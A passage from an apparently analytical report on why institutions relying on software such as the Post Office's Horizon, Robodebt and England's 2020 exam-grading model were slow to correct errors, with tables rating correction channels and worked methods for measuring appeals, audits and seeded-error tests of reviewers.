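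Others had objected before the Council did. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice. That August the national ombudsman published a critical report about the same group that also called for compensation, but he could not order it. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents from ministers, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published evidence of what had happened. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and that the courts shared the blame. The government resigned a month later.

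The courts made a different mistake here than in the Horizon cases. Castleton's judge accepted a false figure, so evidence about the software might have changed the result. A Dutch mother could prove how much she had paid and still lose. With better access to the risk model, she would have learned why the authority had picked her claim, and perhaps exposed discrimination, but she would still have owed the same amount.

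### Four days in August

England canceled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank pupils in each subject. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years.

For most classes the model ignored the predicted grades and used only the ranking. It estimated the share of a school's pupils who should get each grade in a subject as

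*P = C + r × (q − p)*.

*C* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. *q* is the share the model predicts for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, *p* is the share it predicts for the previous pupils in the same way, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available.

Suppose 10 percent of a school's pupils usually get an A in chemistry. The model predicts 14 percent for this year's class and 12 percent for past classes. Only half of this year's class have earlier results that the model can use, so it adds half the difference, giving 10 + 0.5 × (14 − 12) = 11 percent. In a class of 20, that is about two As, which go to the two pupils the teacher ranked highest. The third-ranked pupil cannot get an A, however good her work was. An excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore lose a grade because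 of how other people had performed.

Ofqual made an exception for very small classes, relying wholly or partly on teachers' predictions because past results are a poor guide for a handful of pupils. Private schools had more small classes, so their pupils benefited more from these generous predictions.

Results for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, came out on August 13. About 39 percent of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. The formal appeal system offered little help, since pupils could not appeal by themselves and schools could mainly challenge errors in data or procedure. On August 15 Ofqual published rules for appeals based on practice exams, then withdrew them the same evening. Pupils protested in the streets, members of the governing party complained, and lawyers prepared lawsuits. On August 17 the government gave pupils the higher of their teachers'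 predicted grade and the model's.

Several things made this easier than correcting Horizon. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with friends' results and teachers' expectations. Their families included journalists, lawyers and supporters of the government. This fits the prediction in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people who cannot leave will organize when a shock hits everyone at once. The postmasters faced their shortfalls separately, and some later said that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having problems.

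Ofqual also had a substitute for every grade it had calculated, because it had already collected teachers' grades. Schools did not need to do any new work. Nobody had tested a year of results based on teachers' judgment alone, so this fallback was weaker than that of a benefit agency that regularly pays claims by hand. But without the teachers' grades, the government could have admitted the error just as quickly and still needed weeks or months to produce better grades.

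Even this correction caused problems. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 28 percent under the model to about 38 percent, which made the results much less comparable with other years. Some universities had already filled the places that pupils lost on August 13, and asked pupils to wait a year.

England's government went ahead with the model despite early warnings. The parliamentary committee had asked in July whether it would be fair to disadvantaged pupils, and Scotland had published grades from a similar model on August 4 and withdrawn them a week later. England's government changed its policy only after pupils had seen their results.

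### How much of the delay came from dependence?

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the institution could have corrected its mistake while keeping the same software, or could have operated without that software.

The Australian government did not need Robodebt. Before the scheme, staff checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, often by contacting employers. They could return to this, and the government abandoned averaging with a single announcement. But ending the scheme meant losing expected savings, because ministers had counted on it to save more than A$1 billion. Budget policy and officials who concealed legal advice therefore explain the delay better than technological dependence does.

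The Dutch tax authority could also have selected claims for checking without its risk model. The demands for full repayment came from a reading of the law, which staff could have applied by hand. Automation may have determined which families suffered, and secrecy about it hid possible discrimination, but neither explains why the courts upheld the demands for so long.

This agrees with the reasons Carney cites from the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester for why courts, tribunals and other checks on automated welfare systems failed in several countries. They include complex rules, a shortage of legal aid, political pressure to be strict with claimants, and little interest in examining government algorithms closely, which is the only one of these specific to software.

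Of the four failures, Horizon is the strongest evidence that dependence delays correction, but dependence explains only part of the delay. The Post Office could have canceled doubtful debts while still using Horizon, so it did not need to replace the software to treat postmasters fairly. Branches still use a version of it, and Williams has warned that it may be less reliable than he once assumed.

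Dependence mattered more for evidence. Postmasters had to use Horizon, and once it replaced their paper accounts, many had no separate record to prove it wrong. The Post Office needed Fujitsu for detailed transaction data and expert witnesses. Its contract limited how much of this data it could request without paying extra, which discouraged investigators from asking. Some staff may also have trusted the figures because of automation bias.

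Dependence also gave the Post Office a reason to conceal what it knew. If Horizon was shown to be unreliable in one branch, people would question the accounts of thousands of others. An internal report in August 2010 advised against an independent review, partly because any sign that the Post Office doubted Horizon would mean halting its prosecutions. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but people already convicted did not learn of the warning until 2020.

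Concealment was still a choice, because an organization that depended just as heavily on its software could have told defendants about the known bugs in 2000. Many of the convictions would then probably not have happened. The exam case provides some evidence that a fallback speeds up correction, but it differs from the others in too many ways to show how much. For example, the government was correcting a single set of results and did not have to admit to years of false accusations.

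### Failures that nobody has discovered

All four cases became scandals because a channel for correction eventually worked. The postmasters found an investor to fund their lawsuit, Amato's claim for interest allowed her case to continue, and two Dutch politicians persisted for years. If these efforts had failed, researchers might have no Horizon or Robodebt scandal to study. The cases therefore cannot show how often wrong decisions by software are never corrected.

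Known cases can also make correction look faster than it is. Suppose each hidden failure has a 5 percent chance of coming to light each year, so the average delay is 20 years. Twenty years after a group of failures began, 36 percent would still be hidden (0.95<sup>20</sup>), and the others would have taken just under nine years on average to emerge. Researchers who counted only the known cases would underestimate the average delay by more than half.

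An earlier Post Office software failure stayed hidden for longer than Horizon's. In 1992 the Post Office introduced an accounting program called Capture, which some branches used before Horizon. As with Horizon, the Post Office accused postmasters of owing money because of shortfalls in their accounts, and prosecuted some of them. Few people outside the affected families had heard of Capture until publicity about Horizon in early 2024 led former users to come forward. That September, more than 20 years after the program went out of use, investigators hired by the government concluded that there was a reasonable likelihood that it had created false shortfalls.

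## Which channels are most vulnerable?

Some channels did far more than others to correct the four public failures. Tribunal members canceled individual Robodebt bills for more than two years without stopping the scheme, for example, while one joint lawsuit discredited Horizon. An institution that relies heavily on a technical system may therefore lose some means of correction and keep others. Five questions help to predict which ones it will lose:

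- Who must act first? A channel is more vulnerable if it starts only when an affected person notices an error.
- Who holds the evidence? Challengers are at a disadvantage if only the system's operator or supplier has it.
- How does the cost of review grow with volume? A surge does more damage if every extra case takes another hour of someone's time.
- Can a remedy reach the whole system? If it corrects only one case, the same rule can produce the next error.
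- Does the channel rely on the system it checks? People who cannot do their work without the software, or without its supplier's help, will find it hard to act against either.

The table rates how vulnerable eight channels are in an institution that depends heavily on its software, such as the benefit agency with no fallback. Ratings marked E are based mainly on evidence (published data or documented cases), and those marked J are based on judgment. The rows run from most to least vulnerable. Their order involves some judgment, as does the choice between high, medium and low, even for ratings marked E.

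| Channel | Waits for victims to act | Lacks its own evidence | Cost rises with volume | Fixes only single cases | Relies on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | High (J) | Low (J) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | High (E) |
| Individual appeals | High (E) | High (E) | High (E) | High (E) | Medium (J) |
| Human review | Low (J) | Medium (J) | High (E) | High (J) | High (J) |
| Ombudsmen | Medium (E) | Medium (E) | High (E) | Medium (E) | Low (J) |
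| Information requests and journalism | Medium (J) | High (E) | Medium (E) | Medium (E) | Low (J) |
| Audits | Low (J) | High (E) | Low (J) | Medium (E) | Medium (E) |
| Legislatures | Medium (E) | Medium (E) | Low (J) | Low (E) | Low (J) |
| Collective lawsuits | Medium (E) | Medium (E) | Low (J) | Low (E) | Low (J) |

Exit is the most vulnerable channel. Customers can leave without having to prove anything, but only if they have an alternative. Britain's Home Office kept paying too much for the Airwave radio network because the emergency services had no other network to use.

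Individual appeals have the most ratings of "high". Human review does not require a complaint, but reviewers usually see one case at a time, and if their agency depends on the software, they may have to rely on it for the facts. Auditors can choose what to examine but often need the supplier's cooperation. They may also need AI to get through the evidence, as the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack did.

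Courts and legislatures are the least vulnerable channels because dependence does them less direct damage. They can force an institution to disclose documents and can change a rule for everyone, but they are slow and few people can get their attention. They also learn of many problems through the more vulnerable channels. A lawyer who wants to sue over the back-wages rule has to find clients, and will find fewer if claimants no longer realize that the agency made a mistake.

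A new rule does not guarantee a correction either. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements in which public records confirmed that agencies had implemented some of them, but fewer than 40 percent.

### Appeals that go to an outsider automatically

An appeal is less vulnerable if it can reach an independent reviewer without further effort from the person appealing. American health insurance offers a rough comparison. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses 2025 figures from the largest insurers in three markets, covering about 71 million people.

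| Market | Main group covered | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | If the insurer upholds a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | People aged 65 and over | 12% | 67% | An independent reviewer automatically gets the case |
| Medicaid managed care | People with low incomes | 14% | 47% | No automatic outside medical review |
| Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace | People who buy their own insurance | 18% | 43% | No automatic outside medical review |

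KFF's 67 percent figure covers only standard requests to the largest insurers and is weighted by enrollment, so it does not show a fall from the higher Medicare Advantage figure for 2024.

The US health department's inspector general has suggested that outside review may help explain the gap between the markets. An independent reviewer sees every denial that a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds, which gives the insurer an incentive to review the case carefully the first time. Most denials upheld by Medicaid insurers go no further. KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* reports that patients took only 2 percent of upheld denials to a state hearing.

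But the markets also cover different patients and treatments. Within Medicare Advantage, insurers overturned 95 percent of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, according to RISE's *OIG puts new numbers on Medicare Advantage prior authorization*. For long-term care hospitals, the figure was 36 percent, according to a MedCity News (2026) report on the same inspector general's work. Both groups had automatic review, so the type of care can change the overturn rate by more than the whole gap between the markets.

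Overturn rates also differ between insurers. UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid, without automatic review, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40 percent in Medicare Advantage, with automatic review. Centene's figures fit the inspector general's suggestion better. It overturned more than 90 percent in Medicare Advantage, 54 percent in the ACA marketplace and no more than 48 percent in Medicaid. Comparing markets within one company removes the differences between companies, but not the differences between the patients in each market.

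Audits could also explain part of the gap. According to HHS OIG, the inspector general's office, the federal agency that runs Medicare checks a sample of Medicare Advantage denials each year, while most states did much less to check denials in Medicaid. Medicare Advantage insurers may be careful because they expect these audits.

The figures may also have been counted differently. The government tells insurers to combine internal appeals and outside reviews in a single figure. If Medicare Advantage insurers followed this guidance, the 67 percent includes some reversals by the independent reviewer. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals they received, so we cannot tell whether patients in one market were choosier about which denials to appeal.

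Automatic referral clearly brings more disputes to an outside reviewer, but these figures cannot show how much more careful it makes insurers. Referral also happens only after a patient's first appeal, which most patients never make.

### Rulings that a platform can ignore

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets social media users in the European Union ask an independent body to review the removal of a post, the suspension of an account, or a platform's refusal to remove something harmful. The platform pays for the review and must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the ruling.

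Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Of these, 12,400 were eligible, and the centre made about 10,300 decisions. There were nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first.

Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed post and may decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days. It did this in 7,378 cases, or 72 percent of its decisions. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Including defaults, platforms lost 88 percent of decisions, but that figure reflects missing evidence more than bad moderation. Defaults made up only about half of the decisions in the centre's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covered an earlier, overlapping period.

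People with suspended accounts submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. The centre says platforms are often unable or unwilling to provide the post that led to the suspension. YouTube shared nothing in the first year, saying the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to Columbia Gorge News. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has started sending content.

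Even winning a dispute often does not change what the platform does. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left online, and the centre sided with them in 68 percent. The centre knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform then carried out the decision.

In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues compare reports from five dispute bodies, including Berlin-based User Rights, where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases, a figure that includes rulings on missing information. The final outcome matched its recommendation in about 90 percent of TikTok cases but about 13 percent of cases involving Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The law and the dispute body were the same, so much of the difference probably comes from the companies,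 though the mix of disputes may also have differed.

The dispute bodies rely on the platforms for evidence, compliance and money. RTÉ reports that the Appeals Centre began with a grant from the Meta Oversight Board Trust and now charges platforms for each case. The centre says it is independent of Meta. One advantage of the fees is that the centre's income can grow with its caseload. The fees also give platforms a reason to make fewer mistakes, as Eder and colleagues point out.

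Platforms still make most corrections to moderation decisions themselves. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by early 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions through the companies' own complaint systems, and the companies had reversed about 30 percent of them. No outside body can correct mistakes on that scale, but the companies decide which complaints to accept. The campaign group HateAid (2025) tested the reporting, complaint and dispute systems of very large platforms and found serious deficiencies.

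### Complaints that crowd out investigations

An ombudsman who can investigate on her own initiative usually has to handle individual complaints from the same budget. In a hypothetical office of 100 staff, 90 handle complaints and 10 work on her own investigations. If complaints rise by 10 percent and each takes as long as before, she needs 99 staff to handle them. That leaves one for her own investigations, a cut of 90 percent.

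The public services ombudsman for Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, 10 percent more than the year before, and has had to put new cases in a queue (Haines, *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*). Her casework director told a committee of the Welsh parliament in October 2025 that moving staff to help in one area soon caused problems in another. The casework director partly blamed AI tools, which help people write complaints but sometimes misinform them about the ombudsman's powers. Some people also complain to the ombudsman before raising the problem with the public body.

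In 2019 the office gained the power to start wider investigations on its own initiative. By the time of the hearing it had launched two, into homelessness in 2022 and the needs of carers in 2024, and was planning a third on social housing. Rising complaints may partly explain why there were so few, but the office did not say so. It warned that such investigations would be at risk if the Welsh parliament failed to pass a budget, because its funding would temporarily fall to 75 percent of the previous year's. Its average investigation time had improved to 53 weeks. The Welsh figures are therefore better evidence that the office is under pressure than that this pressure has already prevented investigations.

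A separate budget for own-initiative investigations would protect them from a surge in complaints. Some complainants would then wait longer, unless the investigations removed enough faults to reduce the number of complaints.

### Challenging AI together

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public challenges to AI and other algorithms, tracing how institutions responded and what changed. The challengers included affected individuals, campaign groups, unions, employees and some regulators.

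Institutions commonly denied responsibility or harm, defended the algorithm, withheld information, disputed people's right to challenge them, or made limited concessions. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, and nearly half of them had their hours cut substantially. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit, much as the Australian agency canceled the debts of people who sued. Arkansas eventually gave up the algorithm after lawsuits and a public outcry.

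Even a successful collective lawsuit can take many years to change a system. Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. The people affected sued, arguing that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest cuts, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula. Idaho had not fully done so by 2026, 14 years into the dispute.

Institutions resolved disputes over their systems faster when they had alternatives. Pi and colleagues identify four systems whose operators resolved the dispute within the year it began, including England's exam-grading model and an algorithm Stanford University used to allocate COVID-19 vaccines. All four institutions had low-cost alternatives, which fits the idea that dependence delays correction. But the harm in these cases was also immediate and easy to trace to a particular decision, and the publicity was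 intense, so the alternatives may not have been decisive.

Collective pressure can also have the opposite limitation to an individual appeal, because it can change a service while the people affected are still waiting for a remedy. After press coverage and pressure from regulators, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' use of its chats before any of the lawsuits by affected families had ended.

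Pi and colleagues selected well-documented cases and stopped when further cases added no new types of challenge or response. Their sample shows how such disputes can unfold, but not how often they succeed. It also leaves out groups that attracted no attention, so it probably makes collective action look more effective than it is.

### What would change the order

A tested fallback or a usable second supplier would move exit from the top of the table to near the bottom. It would also make human review less vulnerable, because caseworkers could more easily halt doubtful refusals. A contract can have the opposite effect. Employee protests helped end Google's work on Project Maven, an AI project for the US military. According to Pi and colleagues, similar protests over Project Nimbus failed because Google's contract with the Israeli government prevents it from withdrawing its services.

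Individual appeals would be much stronger if one ruling obliged the agency to correct the rule and reopen similar cases. Under such a requirement, the Australian agency would have had to appeal the 2017 tribunal rulings against Robodebt or stop billing everyone else based on average income. Automatic referral to an outside reviewer would also help if the reviewer could obtain the evidence and enforce the result. Without those powers, a benefit tribunal could, like the European dispute bodies, issue thousands of rulings that change little.

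Auditors might do better than courts if they had a contractual right to test the software and the power to order changes, because they could find an error before anyone sued. Lawsuits would become more vulnerable if investors stopped funding them or if companies used their terms of service to send disputes to courts that favored the companies. Several European regulators have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

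The order in the table is also more realistic for errors that affect people separately, as the back-wages refusals do, than for one that affects everyone at once, as England's exam grades did.

The low ratings for reliance depend on courts, journalists, ombudsmen and legislators being able to work without the system they are examining. If they all used the same company's AI model to search and summarize evidence, a single fault in that model could weaken several channels at once.

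## Which measurements reveal that a channel is weakening?

An agency that relies on software can rarely tell from the figures it already collects whether its appeals and reviews still correct errors. Low numbers of appeals or overrides can mean that the software is accurate or that the channel is failing. To find out which, the agency has to look for errors that nobody reported and test its reviewers on errors it has planted.

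### Eight indicators

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Appeals ÷ adverse decisions | Case records | How easy it is to appeal |
| Overturn rate | Appeals that change the decision ÷ appeals decided | Appeal records | Which people choose to appeal |
| Time to remedy against time to harm | Days from decision to correction ÷ days from decision to serious harm | Appeal records, plus dates of evictions or missed treatment | Unfinished cases, which have no end date |
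| Backlog per reviewer | Open cases ÷ full-time reviewers | Case and staff records | Length and difficulty of cases |
| Access to a human with authority | Test calls that reach someone able to change the decision within five days ÷ all test calls | Trained callers with test cases | Authority that exists only on paper |
| Override rate | Results that reviewers change ÷ results they review | Software logs | The software's own error rate |
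| Seeded-error detection | Planted errors that reviewers catch ÷ errors planted | A test by independent staff | How closely planted errors resemble real ones |
| Rule correction | Successful appeals that lead to a changed rule and a review of similar cases ÷ all successful appeals | Appeal records and the software's change log | One-off mistakes, which need no new rule |

The appeal rate depends heavily on how easy it is to complain. Schmitz and colleagues cite research on Boston, where residents reported 33 percent more problems after the city introduced an app for requesting services, though the city may have had no more problems than before. A rise in appeals after chatbots become common would be equally weak evidence that decisions have become worse.

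If a tenant faces eviction eight months after a refusal and the agency pays her after twelve, the time to remedy divided by the time to harm is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 means the money came too late. The agency should also report the share of successful appellants it paid before the harm occurred, because a good average can obscure late payments to the people who had the least time. It should group cases by the month of the original refusal, too. Otherwise a tribunal that decides easy new cases and leaves difficult old ones waiting will seem to have become faster.

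A backlog can take longer to clear even if it doesn't grow. Suppose ten reviewers have 600 open cases, or 60 each, and each reviewer closes 20 a month. If no new cases arrived, they could clear the backlog in three months. If longer submissions make each case take 50% longer to review, they will need four and a half months, but the backlog per reviewer will still be 60.

A change of software can also add to reviewers' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. An agency that switched from the second system to the first would need about a third more reviewing, which it could not have predicted from the accuracy figures.

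Test callers need to record whether the person who answers can change anything. A count of answered calls would have made the Horizon helpline look accessible, but Lee Castleton called it 91 times and the Post Office still sued him.

The rule-correction indicator covers a failure that the overturn rate can miss. The agency behind Robodebt, for example, canceled individual debts but kept its averaging method. An agency should not expect a score of 100 percent, because some errors, such as a clerk's typing mistake, don't call for a new rule. The agency could exclude such cases if someone outside it checks how it classifies them.

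### A 44.5 percent error rate that is easy to misread

A published indicator for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people with low incomes in the United States buy food, illustrates the danger of relying on one figure. States audit a sample of the cases in which they denied, suspended or ended someone's benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that the audits found at least one error in 44.5 percent of these cases in the 2023 fiscal year.

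But the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17 percent of cases. The other errors included late or unclear letters and mistakes in procedure. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear letter counts as an error even if the state was right to refuse.

The 2024 state rates ranged from 18.4 percent in Idaho to 82.3 percent in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, treated these rates as the share of eligible people whom states had wrongly turned away, and concluded that this had happened to more than half of eligible people in 14 states. The rates cannot support that conclusion, because a state could reach a very high rate by sending a badly worded letter to everyone it correctly refused.

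The national rate rose from 23 percent in 2016 to about 45 percent in 2023. Without the breakdown for each year, we cannot tell how much of the rise came from wrong decisions. Even a rise caused entirely by poor letters would be a warning sign, because people need a clear letter to notice that a decision is wrong.

### What appeal and overturn rates can mean together

The appeal rate and the overturn rate are more useful as a pair, but every combination still has at least two explanations.

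| Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Explanation if the channel is healthy | Explanation if the channel is weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The software makes fewer errors, so fewer people have good cases | People give up, and reviewers repeat the original decision |
| Falls | Rises | Clearer letters persuade people with weak cases not to appeal | Appealing is so difficult that only people with lawyers or very strong cases persist |
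| Rises | Falls | Easier appeals bring in some weak cases, and reviewers still correct at least as many errors | Overloaded reviewers skim appeals and miss good cases |
| Rises | Rises | Better advice and access to evidence help more people win | The software makes many more errors, and appeals correct a smaller share of them |

Both explanations in a given row can also be partly true. For example, an agency might improve its software in the same year that it closes its local offices, so that people make fewer appeals both because there are fewer errors and because appealing is harder.

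### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

An audit of unappealed decisions can distinguish between most of these explanations. Staff who had no part in the original decisions reinvestigate a random sample of refusals. They need original documents, and preferably a conversation with the claimant, because an audit that uses the software's own records will repeat the software's mistakes.

In an invented example, an agency refuses 10,000 claims in each of two years. In the first year 1,000 people appeal and 600 win. In the second year 500 appeal and 200 win, so both the appeal rate and the overturn rate fall. Each year auditors also reinvestigate 400 refusals that nobody appealed. The last two columns show two results the auditors might get in the second year.

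| | First year | Second year, if decisions improved | Second year, if the channel weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappealed refusals | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Wrong refusals in the sample of 400 | 40 (10%) | 8 (2%) | 56 (14%) |
| Estimated errors among all unappealed refusals | 900 | 190 | 1,330 |
| Errors corrected on appeal | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of errors corrected | 40% | 51% | 13% |

The last row uses the formula

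share corrected = *W* / (*W* + *U × e*),

where *W* is the number of successful appeals, *U* the number of unappealed refusals, and *e* the share of sampled refusals that turned out to be wrong. For simplicity, the example assumes that reviewers never reject a good appeal. If they might, the auditors should also sample rejected appeals and add those errors to the bottom of the fraction. This second sample is essential when appeals rise and the overturn rate falls, because it shows whether reviewers are rejecting weak cases or missing strong ones.

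American unemployment insurance has a large program of this kind. Independent investigators in each state audit weekly random samples of paid and refused claims, according to the Department of Labor. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, explains that the program covers at least 150 refusals a year in each of three categories: too little past income, a disqualifying reason for leaving the last job, and other rules, such as the duty to look for work. Investigators read the file and also gather new facts. In 2023 they found that 11 to 13 percent of refusals in each category were improper, meaning the person was entitled to benefits.

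The program also separates errors that states should correct from other errors. In 2023, California's monetary refusals, which are based on past income, had an error rate of 97 percent, but only about 26 percent were improper. Most of the others were failures to follow the right procedure for people who did not qualify anyway.

The government publishes a second figure, the *adjusted* improper denial rate, which leaves out errors that the agency or an appeal had corrected by the time the audit finished. The gap between the two rates therefore shows how much error the ordinary channels had corrected by then. In an example report for an unnamed state in the Department of Labor's *ETA Advisory File*, the rates for monetary denials are 11.55 and 10.55 percent, so the channels had corrected about 9 percent of the errors (1.00/11.55). This underestimates their eventual effect, because investigators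 should finish most audits within 90 days and some appeals take longer.

Published appeal figures for Medicare Advantage are consistent with both an excellent appeals process and a very poor one, and a smaller audit helps distinguish between them. The HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports on a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019, selected regardless of whether anyone had appealed. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

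If that figure is typical, unappealed denials must have been wrong far less often than appealed ones, more than 80 percent of which insurers overturned that year. But many wrong denials still stood. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed about 3 percent of the prior authorization denials, while the industry's figures for all of 2019 imply a little over 6 percent. Even if every reversal corrected a wrong denial, insurers corrected at most about a quarter of the errors using the lower figure, or half using the higher one. Both estimates are rough, since the audit covered one week and insurers sometimes reverse a denial because they received new documents.

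Audits also miss some failures. FRAC points out that some SNAP applicants cannot get through to a caseworker for the interview they need. The state records that they failed to complete it, and the audit counts the denial of benefits as correct. Test calls would reveal this problem, so an agency needs them even if it has a good audit.

### How many errors to plant

A seeded-error test measures whether reviewers notice mistakes. At the housing-benefit agency, independent staff could take old claims, change the software's income figure so that each refusal is wrong, and mix the files into a caseworker's ordinary work. The caseworker should not know which files were altered, and someone must remove them before any letters go out.

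Suppose reviewers used to catch 80 percent of errors and the agency wants to know whether this has fallen to 60 percent. With too few planted cases, luck could hide the fall or create a false one. The number needed in each period is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

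Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the old and new catch rates, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall.

With catch rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.7. The top of the fraction is (1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.632)², or about 3.25, and the bottom is 0.04. The result is just over 81, so the agency should plant 82 cases in each period.

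If reviewers catch 66 of the 82 errors in the first period and 49 of 82 in the second, their catch rate has fallen by about 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 34 points. The agency can therefore be fairly sure that review has become worse, but not by how much. With only 20 planted cases in each period, it would have had just over a one-in-four chance of detecting the same fall.

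Detecting smaller changes requires many more cases. To detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the agency would have to plant about 294 errors in each period. The same formula applies to audits. To detect a rise from 12 to 15 percent in the share of unemployment benefit refusals that are improper, a state would need to audit about 2,000 refusals each year, far more than the required minimum of 150 in each category.

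The formula assumes that each planted case is an independent test. If a few caseworkers handle most of the planted cases, one person's bad week could distort the result, so the agency should spread the cases widely or plant more. Assessing each caseworker separately would take 82 planted errors per person, which is rarely practical.

Planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones. An income figure with three extra zeros is too obvious to show whether a caseworker is checking carefully. The best source for them is mistakes that appeals and random audits have exposed, but these leave out any type of error that nobody has found yet.

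### Looking behind the override rate

The override rate is much more informative if someone also checks the results that reviewers approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals for "rubber-stamping" and asking reviewers to record a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software. Otherwise a caseworker can approve a result with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

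This check would distinguish the two invented agencies that each overrode 90 of 10,000 results. The careful agency missed 10 errors and the careless one missed 810. In a random sample of 500 approvals, auditors would expect about 41 errors at the careless agency and probably none or one at the careful one. An agency could also estimate its software's total errors by dividing the number of correct overrides by the catch rate from a seeded-error test. With 90 correct overrides, the estimate is 100 errors if the catch rate is 90 percent, but 900 if it is 10 percent.

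Reviewers' speed and confidence are easy to measure, but neither reliably shows how accurate their reviews are. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of AI agents. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another experiment, in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault, yet they were confident, so a survey of their confidence would not have revealed the problem.

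### Errors that an institution sees and leaves alone

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests testing human overseers by sending them examples they should flag. One commenter objected that such tests mainly catch expected, easily defined failures and miss institutions that identify a problem but respond slowly or not at all, for instance because they fear legal liability.

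The Horizon case supports the objection, because the Fujitsu employees who already knew about the system's errors might have done well on a seeded-error test. The problem was what Fujitsu and the Post Office did with that knowledge.

The unemployment audits offer some evidence of how often agencies identify a problem but fail to correct it. The table uses national figures from O'Rourke to show what state agencies had done about improper refusals in 2023 before the audit ended. The columns don't add up to 100 percent because the table omits rare categories.

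| What the agency had done | Past income | Reason for leaving job | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved the issue | 13.1% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Identified the issue but took the wrong action | 10.8% | 49.9% | 32.6% |
| Identified the issue but did not resolve it | 20.8% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Failed to follow procedure, so missed the issue | 10.2% | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Followed procedure, which could not detect the error | 44.7% | 20.7% | 37.6% |

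In 32 to 60 percent of improper refusals, depending on the category, the agency had identified the issue but failed to put it right. An agency can do this without knowingly leaving someone without money. For example, an official may realize that a claim depends on why a woman left her job, then judge her reasons wrongly. Cases in which the agency identified an issue and left it unresolved are closer to what the commenter described, and make up 10 to 21 percent.

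Finding an error through an audit does not guarantee a remedy either. In Georgia the state could not pay more than a quarter of the people it had improperly refused over past income, probably because rules make old decisions final.

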